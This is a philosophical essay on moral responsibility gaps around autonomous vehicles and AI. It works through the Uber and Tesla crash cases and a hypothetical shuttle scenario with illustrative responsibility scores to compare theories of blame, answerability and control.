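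The criminal case was much narrower. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

Only the operator was convicted, although the investigators had found fault with several parties, which fits Elish's description. The claim about control fits less well, because the operator had a brake pedal and probably enough time to use it, and her job was largely to watch the road. She had far more control than the shuttle's supervisor, who was watching six vehicles and depended on a warning. Uber's decisions made her inattention more likely and more dangerous, which is a reason to blame Uber as well and perhaps to blame her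 somewhat less, but not to excuse her.

The legal outcome is also an unreliable measure of how much anyone blamed Uber. Prosecutors need a particular offence and evidence that will convince a court. These are often harder to find against a company whose failings are spread over many people. A settlement may show only what the company was willing to pay.

### Could experiments tell us what people deserve?

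The team experiments are good evidence that people give graded ratings of blame, but those ratings are compatible with every reading, since blame can also vary above a threshold. Only judgments about people with very little understanding or control could show whether blame requires some minimum of these or increases with them from zero.

A better test would change the manager's knowledge in small steps. Some participants would read that the manager's report found no problems with the shuttle, others that it mentioned "limitations", others that these limitations concerned poor light, and so on up to the figure of 1 in 50. Everything else would stay the same, including how easily the manager could have learned more. Participants would rate responsibility and blame separately, and could answer "not at all". Ordinary judgment would contain a threshold if ratings of responsibility stayed at zero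 for the first few steps and then jumped, but not if they rose from the first step.

Even then, we would have learned how people judge, not whether they are right. We should not dismiss their judgments altogether, because philosophers rely on judgments of the same kind. Coates and Swenson expect us to agree that Marcia deserves less blame than Thomas, and their theory would be much less attractive if nobody did. But a judgment is weaker evidence if we can explain it by something irrelevant to what the person deserves. An unrelated heart attack does not make the poisoner any better, so the leniency Cushman found gives us no reason to be lenient.

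Robyn's case is harder to classify. If participants blamed her because she broke an undertaking that she understood, they were applying a sensible principle, and the graded reading can explain their indifference to her ability in the last second by counting her earlier control instead. If they did not know how difficult her task was, their judgments might change once they found out, and we should put little weight on them. Her mental lapse was the same size under both explanations, so we cannot decide between them from the ratings alone. The version in which Robyn was attentive is the most troubling, because she kept her undertaking and participants still held her more responsible than anyone else.

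A supervisor who had read about Robyn would expect people to be angry after an accident, even one that no supervisor could have prevented. But the tracing condition concerns legitimate reactions, so a company that relies on its supervisors to take the blame does not meet the condition just because they expect to be blamed.

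## Does partial responsibility close a responsibility gap or only make it smaller?

Blaming the supervisor gives the cyclist someone to be angry with, but it does not close a responsibility gap, because a gap depends on who is responsible, not on who is blamed. On the graded reading, the engineer, the manager and the supervisor are each responsible to some degree. Whether this leaves a gap depends first on what a gap is.

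### No one, or not enough

Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* states a common definition of a responsibility gap before arguing against it. On this definition, there is a gap when no one is morally responsible for the harm an AI system causes, because no one satisfies the control and epistemic conditions. Any positive degree of responsibility therefore closes the gap. Multiplying the invented scores for understanding and control gave the manager a degree of 0.32, the engineer 0.27 and the supervisor 0.06. Under the threshold rule, which required at least 0.5 on both, nobody was responsible, so there is a gap under that rule but not if we multiply.

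This closes the gap rather too easily. Suppose the manager and the engineer had been blameless, with no way of learning about the danger, so that only the supervisor's 0.06 was left. There would still be no gap, even though the only responsible person had relied on a false assurance and had a few seconds to act. That would hardly reassure people who worry about responsibility gaps. The definition makes more sense on the threshold reading, where anyone who is responsible at all has met a substantial minimum.

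Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, argues for a different definition, on which a gap is a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories let us attribute and how much our robust intuitions suggest somebody should have. His reason is that in the standard examples, some people usually are responsible for something. When a ferry sank in the English Channel in 1987 and nearly two hundred people drowned, the official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy. The courts did not impose what might seem an appropriate penalty on anyone, because they could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. The case troubles people because the individual faults look too small for the disaster, and it would be just as troubling if several employees were slightly responsible.

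On Da Silva's definition, partial responsibility usually only makes a gap smaller. It closes the gap only if there is as much responsibility as we intuitively think there should be. But he does not think that every harm for which nobody is responsible leaves a gap. If a storm destroys a house after everyone has taken all reasonable precautions, the owner may want to hold somebody responsible, but nobody in this debate thinks anyone should be held responsible.

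Da Silva traces the mismatch view to the philosophers Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, who set two conditions for a gap. First, it seems fitting to hold some person or persons to account to a certain degree. Second, either there is no candidate, or it is fitting to hold the candidates *individually* to account only to a lesser degree. Da Silva's own definition, however, refers to what we can attribute to "any person or collection of persons". In the shuttle case, the figure to compare with our intuitions is the manager's 0.32 if we must look at people one at a time, but it might be higher if we can look at all three together.

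Whether partial responsibility closes a gap also depends on the kind of responsibility. Some philosophers distinguish accountability, which makes a person a fitting target of blame, from answerability, which means owing others an explanation. Da Silva notes that a gap in one need not be a gap in the other. The manager may owe the cyclist a full explanation of why the evening service began, and be able to give it, while deserving only a little blame. Partial responsibility could then leave no gap in answerability but a large one in accountability.

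### An objection to the concept itself

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, deny that responsibility gaps exist, because they think the idea contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but we cannot blame any human for it. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and that there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute it, which contradicts the second half of the definition.

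They mention in a footnote that a gap could be defined by degree, as a case where we can attribute less blame than the severity of what happened warrants. Their argument would presumably apply to this definition too, so that if a large amount of blame is fitting, it must be possible to attribute that much.

The argument doesn't work against Da Silva's definition, which compares what theories allow with what our intuitions suggest. Intuitions can be wrong, so it can seem that someone should have more responsibility than anyone has, without any contradiction. Köhler and his colleagues' conditions also require only that it *seems* fitting to hold someone to account. The drawback of this defence is that if a gap may result from a mistaken intuition, we can sometimes close it by giving up the intuition, without finding anyone more responsible than we thought.

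Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that the intuition goes wrong in two ways. People conclude too quickly from a bad outcome that somebody deserves blame, forgetting that everyone involved may have a justification or an excuse. They also overlook people who are indirectly to blame. In one example, a machine in a large industrial facility injures a worker because the safety officers and facility managers never put some crucial safety measures in place. The operators have an excuse, but the safety officers and managers may have none.

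The shuttle case could have a culprit of this kind. Someone at the company told the supervisor that the shuttles detect cyclists. If that person had seen the engineer's figures, they may be more responsible than any of the three people we have scored, so it would be a mistake to conclude that there is a responsibility gap before looking for them.

In the later paper *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) compares philosophers' definitions of a responsibility gap and concludes that the current concept is defective. He proposes replacing it with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, and a control misalignment is a failure to distribute control properly.

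Partial responsibility does not close either of these gaps. Investigators might be certain that someone at the company was to blame for the accident and still be unable to find out whether the manager suspected a problem with cyclists. On the graded reading, they must establish how much each person understood, not only whether it was enough, though small mistakes will matter less. The misalignment existed every evening before the accident, because the person who set the hours did not know the failure rate and the person who knew it had no say over them. Working out afterwards that the engineer was responsible to degree 0.27 would not correct this, but the company could have corrected it by requiring the engineer's agreement to any change of hours.

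Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe a related problem they call a control gap. An agent has one if its actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or, if it is a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons, the moral control it should imitate. They say this happens exactly when the agent exposes other people to a morally unacceptable risk. The people who design, build and regulate such machines have a duty to prevent control gaps. On this view, the shuttle presumably had a control gap at dusk but not by day, though its software was the same.

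These concepts are probably more useful to a regulator than to the injured cyclist, who may want to know who owes them an apology. Learning that the company had distributed control badly would not answer that. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks could reply that whoever is to blame owes the apology, and that if nobody is to blame, the injury was an accident. They see no reason to think that any further blame is missing.

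### Compared with what?

To say that some responsibility is missing, we need to know how much there should have been. Philosophers often estimate this by imagining a person in the machine's place. Robert Sparrow, writing about autonomous weapons, observes that a human who had committed the same act as the machine would immediately face a war crimes charge. Johannes Himmelreich includes the comparison in his definition of a responsibility gap. He says there is a gap if a "merely minimal agent", one that can act but cannot respond to moral reasons, does something for which no one is responsible, although a human who had done it would have been.

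We could imagine that the shuttle had a driver who saw the cyclist, knew the danger and had time to brake, but did not. Her degree of responsibility would be 1.0. The most responsible person in the actual case, the manager, has 0.32, so 0.68 is missing. But we could also imagine a driver facing a low sun. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention a sober driver who is not to blame for an accident that happens because the sun is in her eyes. Suppose our driver was only half-blinded and perhaps ought to have slowed down, so that her degree is 0.3. The manager's degree is already slightly higher than that, so nothing is missing.

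Veluwenkamp and Hindriks use the term "anthropomorphic mistake" for taking an adult human as the standard without argument. They think a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is better compared to a young child, and young children are not to blame for what they do. This is a good reason to doubt the adult standard, but it does not show that nobody has anything to answer for. When a toddler wanders into the road and causes a crash, people ask who was supposed to be looking after them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would agree, since they accuse others of overlooking this kind of indirect blame.

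It is also unclear how well the imagined driver should be able to see. A driver with the shuttle's abilities would miss 1 in 50 cyclists at dusk. She would be seriously at fault for driving in the evening at all if she knew this about herself, but she would have a good excuse if she could not have known it. The shuttle has no beliefs about how well it detects cyclists, so we would have to decide what she knew, and the obvious way is to base it on what the people running the shuttle knew. But then she is no longer an independent standard, because we have worked out her responsibility from theirs.

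The severity of the harm would be a worse standard. By that standard, the gap would have been larger if the cyclist had died instead of surviving with injuries, even though everyone would have known and done the same things. A storm that kills hundreds would also leave an enormous gap.

A more promising standard is how the company should have arranged things. The tracing condition requires one person who understands the machine and accepts being answerable for it. A manager with the engineer's understanding (0.9) and the actual manager's control (0.8) would have been responsible to degree 0.72, which is 0.40 more than the actual manager. However, such a manager would probably not have changed the hours, and the accident would not have happened. If so, the company's arrangement mainly deprived the cyclist of protection, and only secondarily of someone to blame. This supports Veluwenkamp's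 view that control is the more important problem.

The size of the gap also depends on whether we score the real manager at 0.32 or at 0.72, which includes what the manager could easily have learned. At 0.72, there is no gap by this standard either.

| Standard of comparison | Expected degree | Missing if the manager has 0.32 | Missing if the manager has 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed driver who could have braked | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
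| Manager with the engineer's understanding | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Driver half-blinded by the sun | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Young child | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The facts of the accident are the same in every row. People who disagree about whether partial responsibility closes the gap may therefore agree about how responsible everyone was but have different comparisons in mind.

### Can we add the scores together?

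These figures all compare the manager alone with the standard. If we could add the three people's degrees, the total would be 0.65. The gap would then be only 0.35 compared with the informed driver, and almost nothing compared with the better-informed manager. But if we score the real manager at 0.72, the total is 1.05. The company would then have slightly more responsibility than a driver who saw the cyclist and deliberately did not brake, which suggests that something is wrong with adding the degrees.

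In 1985, Zimmerman warned against the idea that each outcome carries a fixed amount of responsibility, so that everyone's share shrinks as more people become involved. Kaiserman calls this the pie fallacy, and explains it by comparing the two pairs of assassins in Bernstein's puzzle with a lone assassin, who is fully responsible for his victim's death. In the pair where either bullet would have been enough to kill, each assassin does exactly what the lone assassin did. It would be odd if he were only half as responsible because a stranger fired too. Each is fully responsible, and if full responsibility counts as 1, their degrees of responsibility for a single death add up to 2.

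Zimmerman thinks that each assassin is as responsible as if he had acted alone, even when the hardy victim dies only because both bullets hit. He argues that every cause depends on the co-operation of other things. A single bullet kills only if there is no wall in the way and the victim is not wearing a bulletproof vest. If this dependence doesn't reduce the assassin's responsibility, it shouldn't matter that the co-operation sometimes comes from another person.

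Kaiserman agrees with Zimmerman where either bullet would have been enough, but not where both were needed. When we judge responsibility, we treat the missing vest as a background condition and the other bullet as one of the causes. Each assassin therefore only contributed to causing the death, and is less responsible than if he had caused it alone. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives the opposite result, but Kaiserman suspects it appeals to people only because of the pie fallacy.

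Each assassin's degree of responsibility is lower because of what his own bullet contributed, not because somebody else is responsible for the rest, so this correction does not bring back the pie, with half for each assassin. If one of the two bullets had come from a gun that went off by itself, the remaining assassin would still be only partly responsible, and no one would be responsible for the other part. Kaiserman makes a similar point about a man who plants a bomb and lights its fuse, which fizzles out. If a passer-by relights the fuse and the bomb kills someone, the man is less responsible than if the fuse had kept burning. The same is true if lightning relights it, even though lightning is not responsible for anything.

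So the manager can be responsible to degree 0.32 without there being another 0.68 that somebody should bear. We would infer that 0.68 is missing only if we assumed that the responsibility for every injury must add up to 1. This assumption is easy to overlook when we compare the manager with the informed driver. The driver would have been more responsible than the manager, but it doesn't follow that someone must be that responsible for the cyclist's injuries.

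The bomb example also suggests that a machine's unpredictability affects how responsible people are. Kaiserman thinks that what we treat as background depends on what is normal, meaning typical, working as designed or permitted. If the shuttle fails to detect 1 in 50 cyclists every evening, such failures are typical of it at dusk, and we may well treat them as part of the background against which the manager's decision caused the injury. If it fails in a way it never has before, the failure looks more like the lightning. The manager would then be less responsible for the injury, and no one else's responsibility would increase to compensate.

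Adding is wrong even if we interpret each person's product as the chance that they would have prevented the accident. The sum counts some cases twice, because two people might both have been about to prevent it. The chance that at least one of the three would have prevented it is

1 − (1 − 0.27) × (1 − 0.32) × (1 − 0.06) ≈ 0.53

This can never exceed 1, so it avoids results like 1.05. But it assumes that the three chances are independent, which is doubtful because the same company had misinformed both the engineer and the supervisor. In any case, 0.53 measures how well protected the cyclist was, not anyone's degree of responsibility. Adding up scores also cannot settle whether several partly responsible people can together satisfy the demand for responsibility.

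### Shares of liability

Compensation is different because the amount to divide is fixed. If a cyclist loses $100,000 through the fault of two people who are each fully responsible, the cyclist should not receive $200,000. A court that divides the loss between them therefore needs shares that add up to $100,000.

A Florida jury divided responsibility between a driver and a carmaker in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S equipped with Autopilot, a system that could partly drive the car, through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for his phone (Carrier Management, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent (Marquette University Law School, 2025).

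McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury ordered Tesla to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. If the first two sums are Tesla's 33 per cent of the losses, the jury must have put the total losses at about $129 million and McGee's share at about $86 million.

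Like the shares of blame that participants gave Adam and Ben, these percentages compare the two parties without showing how responsible either was. In the shuttle case, dividing each person's degree of responsibility by the total of 0.65 would give the engineer a share of 42 per cent, the manager 49 per cent and the supervisor 9 per cent. These shares would be the same if each person had been only a tenth as responsible, so percentages that have to add up to 100 cannot reveal a responsibility gap of any size.

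The punitive damages also show that a payment can be far out of proportion to a share of the fault. Tesla bore a third of the fault but owed $243 million, nearly twice the apparent total of the losses, because punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant rather than divide a loss.

The verdict may still change. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the trial and afterwards asked the judge to order a new trial, throw out the award or drastically reduce it (Fortune, 2025). The judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and the case went to a federal appeals court, which appears not to have ruled yet. Tesla argues there that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Benavides's estate and Angulo reply that the jury had enough evidence to conclude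 that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

If they are right, McGee resembles the driver in the Delft researchers' example, who accepts responsibility for a car but badly overestimates it. The jury did not treat any such mistake as a complete excuse for McGee or as a reason to clear Tesla. That fits the graded reading but is weak evidence, since the jury was dividing a loss and did not have to decide how much moral responsibility either party had.

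Kaiserman (2017), in *Partial Liability*, argues that defendants should pay only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss, so their shares need not add up to the whole. In most cases, the law instead makes them fully liable or not liable at all. Suppose the manager's decision contributed 60 per cent to the cyclist's injuries and an unforeseeable fault in a sensor contributed the rest. On Kaiserman's principle, the manager would owe 60 per cent of the loss and the cyclist would bear the remainder. A government that found this harsh could pay the remainder from a public fund, without exaggerating how responsible the manager was.

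### When nobody could have understood the risk

On the graded reading, a person who falls below the threshold can still be partly responsible, but only if they understood part of the danger or could have. Responsibility on this reading is understanding multiplied by control, so if everyone scores 0 for understanding, nobody is responsible, no matter how many people were involved or how much control they had.

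Such cases are probably rarer than they look. People can be responsible for a harm without foreseeing how it would come about. Kaiserman points out that a killer who doesn't know his gun fires by electricity is no less responsible for the death. In Porter's care home, nobody could have guessed what would make the robot injure Tom. But anyone who uses a robot to lift frail people can foresee that it might, for some reason, pull too hard. The people who tested the robot may have understood that danger quite well and still deserve no blame, because they took every reasonable precaution against it.

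This way of avoiding a score of 0 can go too far. Everybody knows that machines sometimes fail and that vehicles sometimes hit people. If that knowledge counts as a little understanding, somebody will be slightly responsible for every accident with a machine, including those we would ordinarily put down to bad luck. The graded reading would then close every "no one" gap, but only by making the claim that someone is responsible mean almost nothing. If such general knowledge does not count, people need more specific awareness of a risk to be responsible at all, which is the minimum the hybrid reading requires. Kaiserman's phrase "sufficiently large risk" also suggests such a minimum.

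Suppose a shuttle passes every test anyone could have thought of, then injures a cyclist through a kind of fault nobody had reason to suspect. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call this an accident for which no blame is fitting, so they would see no gap. On Da Silva's definition, there is a gap if people still have a robust intuition that somebody should be responsible. They may well have it, because the injury, unlike storm damage, followed from a company's choice to put the shuttle on the road. But if that choice was reasonable and the company could not have known better, it is hard to see what anyone should be responsible for.

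One response is to ban autonomous machines unless somebody can always be responsible for what they do. Sparrow called for a ban on autonomous weapons partly for this reason. A ban on shuttles would ensure that somebody was to blame for each injury, but if shuttles injured far fewer cyclists than human drivers do, it would also lead to more injuries. Da Silva reports John Danaher's argument that people should sometimes hand a tragic choice to a machine even if nobody will then be responsible for the result. Danaher's argument is about dilemmas in which every option does harm, but it supports the more general point that a responsibility gap is not always worth closing.

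Another response is to find someone who will accept the consequences. The philosopher Christian List suggests that if an AI system cannot be responsible, the law could, as a second-best solution, require someone to accept strict liability for it. The cyclist would then receive compensation. But Da Silva points out that making a person pay does not make them responsible, so the responsibility gap remains. He has similar doubts about apologies. A chief executive who joined the company after the accident can express regret, but it is unclear whether someone can genuinely apologise for an event they played no part in.

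Kiener objects to the idea that executives or commanders can fill a gap because of their position. If they are not blameworthy, they cannot take on the kind of responsibility that was missing, and if they are, it was never missing. He prefers the view that people can sometimes take responsibility after the fact and accept what a fully responsible person would have had to face. David Enoch, whose work he draws on, does not think that people can choose to accept blame. If Enoch is right, the shuttle company could pay the cyclist's bills, explain the fault and promise to repair it, and still no one would be to blame to any degree.

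## If many people are each partly responsible, is anything still missing?

A company that explains a fault to an injured cyclist and promises to repair it is answering for the accident, even if nobody there is to blame. Kiener understands responsibility as answering in this sense, and he argues that accidents with AI therefore leave us with too many responsible people, not too few.

### Answering without being at fault

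Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who has taken every care runs over a child in an accident he could not have foreseen. Most people would be appalled if he told the parents that it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an answer. He should acknowledge his part, describe what happened from his side and assure them that he was being careful, even if they already know all this from someone else.

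Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused it, or contributed to causing it, and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. They need not have foreseen the accident or been able to prevent it. Kiener therefore replaces the control and epistemic conditions with a causal condition and an obligation, which are much easier to satisfy, rather than claiming that the people behind an AI system meet the original conditions. The lorry driver satisfies both new conditions, because all drivers are obliged to guard against hitting pedestrians.

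The argument for this builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. If you have good reason to take your children to the beach but can't go today, you have a reason to go tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The lorry driver took care, but the accident he was trying to prevent happened anyway, so he should do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect from the driver, not as a proof. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that the driver is not answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgment he made.

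With AI, the same two conditions apply to many people at once. Kiener imagines that Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but occasionally mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The software's mistake and the tyres' poor grip together cause a crash. Carol and Dan must both answer for it, and so must any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed to it, however slightly.

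By this standard, the shuttle's manager must certainly answer to the cyclist. The supervisor contributed only by not stopping the shuttle, and Kiener sets aside the question of whether failing to act counts as causing. If it does, the supervisor must answer too, even though multiplying the supervisor's understanding by their control gave a score of only 0.06.

Kiener treats answerability as all-or-nothing. Degrees of responsibility affect only how strong someone's duty to answer is, and perhaps whom the victim should approach first. His view has a threshold, but not one of understanding. Understanding matters only indirectly, because people's obligations depend partly on the skills they have or should have, and cover the risks normally associated with what they are doing. An entirely new kind of harm might therefore fall outside everyone's obligations, but a vehicle hitting a cyclist would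 not.

One objection is that people who worry about responsibility gaps are mostly worried about blame. Kiener replies that there is a gap only if some responsibility is both absent and needed. He doubts that we would also need blame once we had a fair and workable practice of making people answer, though he accepts that blame may be appropriate if the answers reveal a fault. This reply is convincing for the lorry driver, where no blame was due, but less convincing for the shuttle. If the manager answered, "I suspected that it couldn't see cyclists, and I extended the hours anyway", the cyclist would reasonably want more than the explanation.

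### When everyone must answer, who does?

Kiener admits that an abundance of responsible people is itself a problem. A victim cannot in practice call every tester and regulator to account, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust, and in the meantime each can blame the others.

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, by Jiang and Naumov (2025), studies this problem mathematically. In the paper, a person is responsible for a bad outcome if they had an option that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. There is a responsibility gap if nobody had such an option, and responsibility is diffused if several people did. Suppose two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only because both factories polluted it. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible, and each can blame the other.

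The order in which people act can matter. In another example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man from each team to wear the same colour. Each owns a red, a white and a blue costume. They turn up in three different colours, so the team is disqualified.

| How they chose | Who could have guaranteed a match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody | Gap |
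| Ann, then Bob, then Charles | Bob and Charles | Diffusion |
| Bob, then Charles, then Ann | Ann | Neither |

The last arrangement works because Ann chooses after seeing both men's choices and has the final say over whether the team qualifies. Changing the order does not always help. In many American states, a condemned prisoner is spared only if a clemency board and the governor both agree. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it. But the board could not have guaranteed mercy either, since the governor might have refused. Whichever of them decides first, an innocent prisoner can be executed without anyone being responsible in this sense.

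Jiang and Naumov also report a stricter result, which Braham and van Hees proved in 2018, about groups whose members judge an option on several criteria. Suppose three people assess a job candidate on research, teaching and administration, and each finds the candidate weak in a different area. All three would reject the candidate, but the vote on every criterion is 2–1 in favour, so a committee that votes criterion by criterion appoints someone none of them wanted. Braham and van Hees showed that, for groups of this kind, the only rules that avoid both gaps and fragmentation make one member a dictator. Fragmentation is their term for cases where different people are responsible for different aspects of the outcome.

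Responsibility at the shuttle company was fragmented, since one person knew the failure rate and another set the hours. The theorem does not apply directly to this case, because the company was not a committee voting on criteria. The tracing condition is a much milder remedy than a dictator, because one person must satisfy it but need not make every decision.

Outside voting of this kind, rules can sometimes avoid both gaps and diffusion, but it is hard to tell whether a given set of rules does. With 20 people who each choose between two options, a full table of outcomes has over a million entries. If a short logical formula describes the rules instead, checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete and checking for gaps is Π₃-complete. Both problems are generally believed to be harder than NP-complete problems. Surprisingly, checking that the rules avoid both is no harder than checking for diffusion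 alone.

None of this settles who deserves blame, because the definition ignores what people knew. In one of the paper's examples, a man brakes at a yellow light and a lorry too heavy to stop hits him from behind. Only he could have guaranteed there would be no collision, so only he is responsible. Similarly, only the shuttle's manager could have guaranteed that no cyclist would be hurt that evening. The engineer could have passed on the figures, but the manager might have ignored them, and the supervisor might never have received a warning. The company's arrangements therefore had neither a gap nor diffusion, and this would still be true if the manager had been completely misled.

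*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) examines who is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. If a reviewer fails to review an assigned conference paper, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody assigned the paper to a reviewer, the programme chair is responsible for that, and so has second-order responsibility for the missing review. If the chair falls ill and nobody takes over, the question moves up another level. When a fixed number of people each act once, in order, somebody is always responsible at some level, and the number of levels needed is never more than the number of people.

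This idea would apply to the shuttle company if we extended it to cover knowledge. Whoever decided that the engineer's figures need not reach the person who set the hours did not injure the cyclist, but helped create a situation in which everyone had an excuse.

### Four things that could be missing

Whether partial blame is enough also depends on which kind of responsibility is missing. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. They think machines that learn make these gaps worse, but that complicated organisations can produce them without such machines.

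Culpability is blameworthiness for doing wrong, so partial blame can reduce a culpability gap. One reason Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give for caring about these gaps is that people who expect to escape blame have less incentive to be careful. A manager who expects moderate blame has some incentive to read a safety report, but one who expects a hundredth as much has hardly any. Blame spread thinly over many people might therefore do little to prevent accidents, even if it were deserved.

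Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to tell a patient why it reached its conclusion, and blaming the doctor a little would not improve the explanation. Partial understanding does help. The engineer can tell the cyclist how often the shuttle misses people at dusk, and the manager can say why it was running then. Together, their explanations come close to a full account, though we cannot add up their degrees of blame in the same way.

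Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain their decisions to a forum that can question and judge them, such as a parliament or a court. AI can create a gap in this accountability by moving decisions from officials to programmers and private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the systems some American states used to allocate welfare benefits. If a city had hired the shuttle company, a contract that gave the council access to the test results would do more to close this gap than a finding that the engineer was 27 per cent responsible.

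Active responsibility is a forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote goals that society shares, which differs from responsibility in the sense used so far. People can fall short of it in two ways. Some do not realise that they have the duty, like a manager at a technology company who sincerely believes that reducing the harm her products may do is not her job. Others know their duty but lack the training or motivation to fulfil it, like soldiers who use a new weapon illegally because they have learned too little about it and cannot resist pressure from their superiors. Blaming people afterwards cannot close this gap for the cyclist, though it may make future managers more careful.

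### Is the real shortage one of control?

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also think that what happens before an accident matters most. They see the real problem as the control gap, the unacceptable risk that a machine creates. The standard may be stricter for machines than for people, because we forgive some weaknesses as part of being human. We might excuse a driver for being dazzled by the sun but still reject a shuttle whose camera has the same problem.

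The duty to close such gaps makes designers, engineers and manufacturers responsible for what the machine can do, and regulators responsible for where it may operate. They can meet this duty through safety engineering, meaningful human control or social control, or in theory by building a machine that is itself a moral agent. In the shuttle case, keeping to the daytime hours would have been enough.

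Some people fear that companies will use machines to escape blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that anyone who does this deliberately is to blame for doing so. This is a good answer to deliberate schemes, but companies can also end up with such an arrangement without planning it. Perhaps one employee shortened the engineer's report, another left it off an agenda, and a third assumed that the shuttles detect cyclists because nobody had said otherwise. Each fell slightly short in the duty to close the control gap, and we can ask, as we can about the accident, whether many small failures add up to enough blame. Focusing on control is still the better way to protect the next cyclist, but it leaves the question about blame unanswered.

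### Proposals for filling what remains

Suppose an inquiry finds the manager and the engineer each partly to blame, and the cyclist still reasonably feels that this is not enough. Several philosophers have suggested what could be added.

Kiener favours taking responsibility by simple declaration. Like a promise, the declaration creates obligations the person did not have before, such as to explain, to apologise and to see how the victim is recovering. Only people involved in developing or using the system can make it. They take on a duty to answer, but they do not take on blame. Critics objected that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener can use the abundance argument to reply that if many people are already answerable, a volunteer only gives the victim permission to start with them, and nobody is singled out unfairly.

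This solves the problem of whom to approach only if the volunteer is free to refuse. If a company expected its supervisors to step forward after every accident, they would be in much the same position as in a moral crumple zone, though they would owe apologies instead of taking the blame. It would be better if the volunteer could also change how the shuttles run.

Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose that people share the task. In their example, a radiologist believes a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He defers to the system and does not recommend a biopsy. The system is wrong, and the patient dies. Lang and colleagues think hospitals and their staff should take responsibility for explaining the system's conclusions to patients and answering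 for past harm, while the programmers and their companies should take responsibility for anticipating errors and preventing them from happening again.

According to Lang and colleagues, people should accept these tasks even though they are not strictly blameworthy for the harm. Accepting would be admirable and refusing would be wrong, but refusing would not deserve blame. Lang and colleagues take this unusual combination from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, who calls it forced supererogation (supererogatory acts go beyond duty). Refusing would be wrong because everyone involved chose to use a system whose errors nobody could explain or predict.

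That reason may imply too much. Lang and colleagues compare the choice to use the system to a benighting act, an earlier failure like the lifeguard Anne's cigarette break. If the hospital's ignorance were culpable, the hospital would deserve some ordinary blame after all. But if using the system was reasonable because it makes fewer mistakes than radiologists do, the comparison seems unfair.

There is also a practical limit. The gaps in explaining and correcting errors exist because nobody knows why the system made a particular mistake, and accepting the task does not tell them. A hospital can explain why it trusted the system, but not why the system was wrong about this tumour. The shuttle company could explain more, since it already had the engineer's test results. Lang and colleagues do not claim that their proposal works outside medicine, and suspect it suits self-driving cars less well.

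Da Silva (2024), in *When to Fill Responsibility Gaps*, asks when anybody should do this at all. He thinks that responsibility serves certain functions, such as apportioning blame, providing compensation and securing an apology. Someone fills a gap by performing whichever of these functions nobody has yet performed, without becoming responsible for everything that happened. A gap should be filled if it meets six conditions:

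- It arises in circumstances that threaten more than a trivial harm.
- It is unavoidable, or there are good reasons to let it arise.
- Somebody is able to address the harm.
- Addressing the harm would serve one of the functions of responsibility.
- There are reasons to call on a particular person to do it.
- There is no other way to achieve the same thing.

The first condition rules out cases like a pricing program that occasionally overcharges film renters by a dollar, where the remedy would cost more than the harm. The last condition is the most useful in the shuttle case. If an insurance fund can pay the cyclist's medical bills, nobody at the company has to accept personal responsibility for compensation. But a fund cannot give the cyclist a sincere apology, so there may still be a reason to ask the manager for one. The second condition is harder to apply, because the company could easily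 have avoided any gap by sharing its test results. Da Silva accepts that a gap can't be avoided once it has arisen, and that the other conditions can still guide us at that point.

His approach mostly replaces missing blame with something else that serves the victim. It can even fulfill some of the functions of blame, but performing those functions does not make a person deserve more blame.

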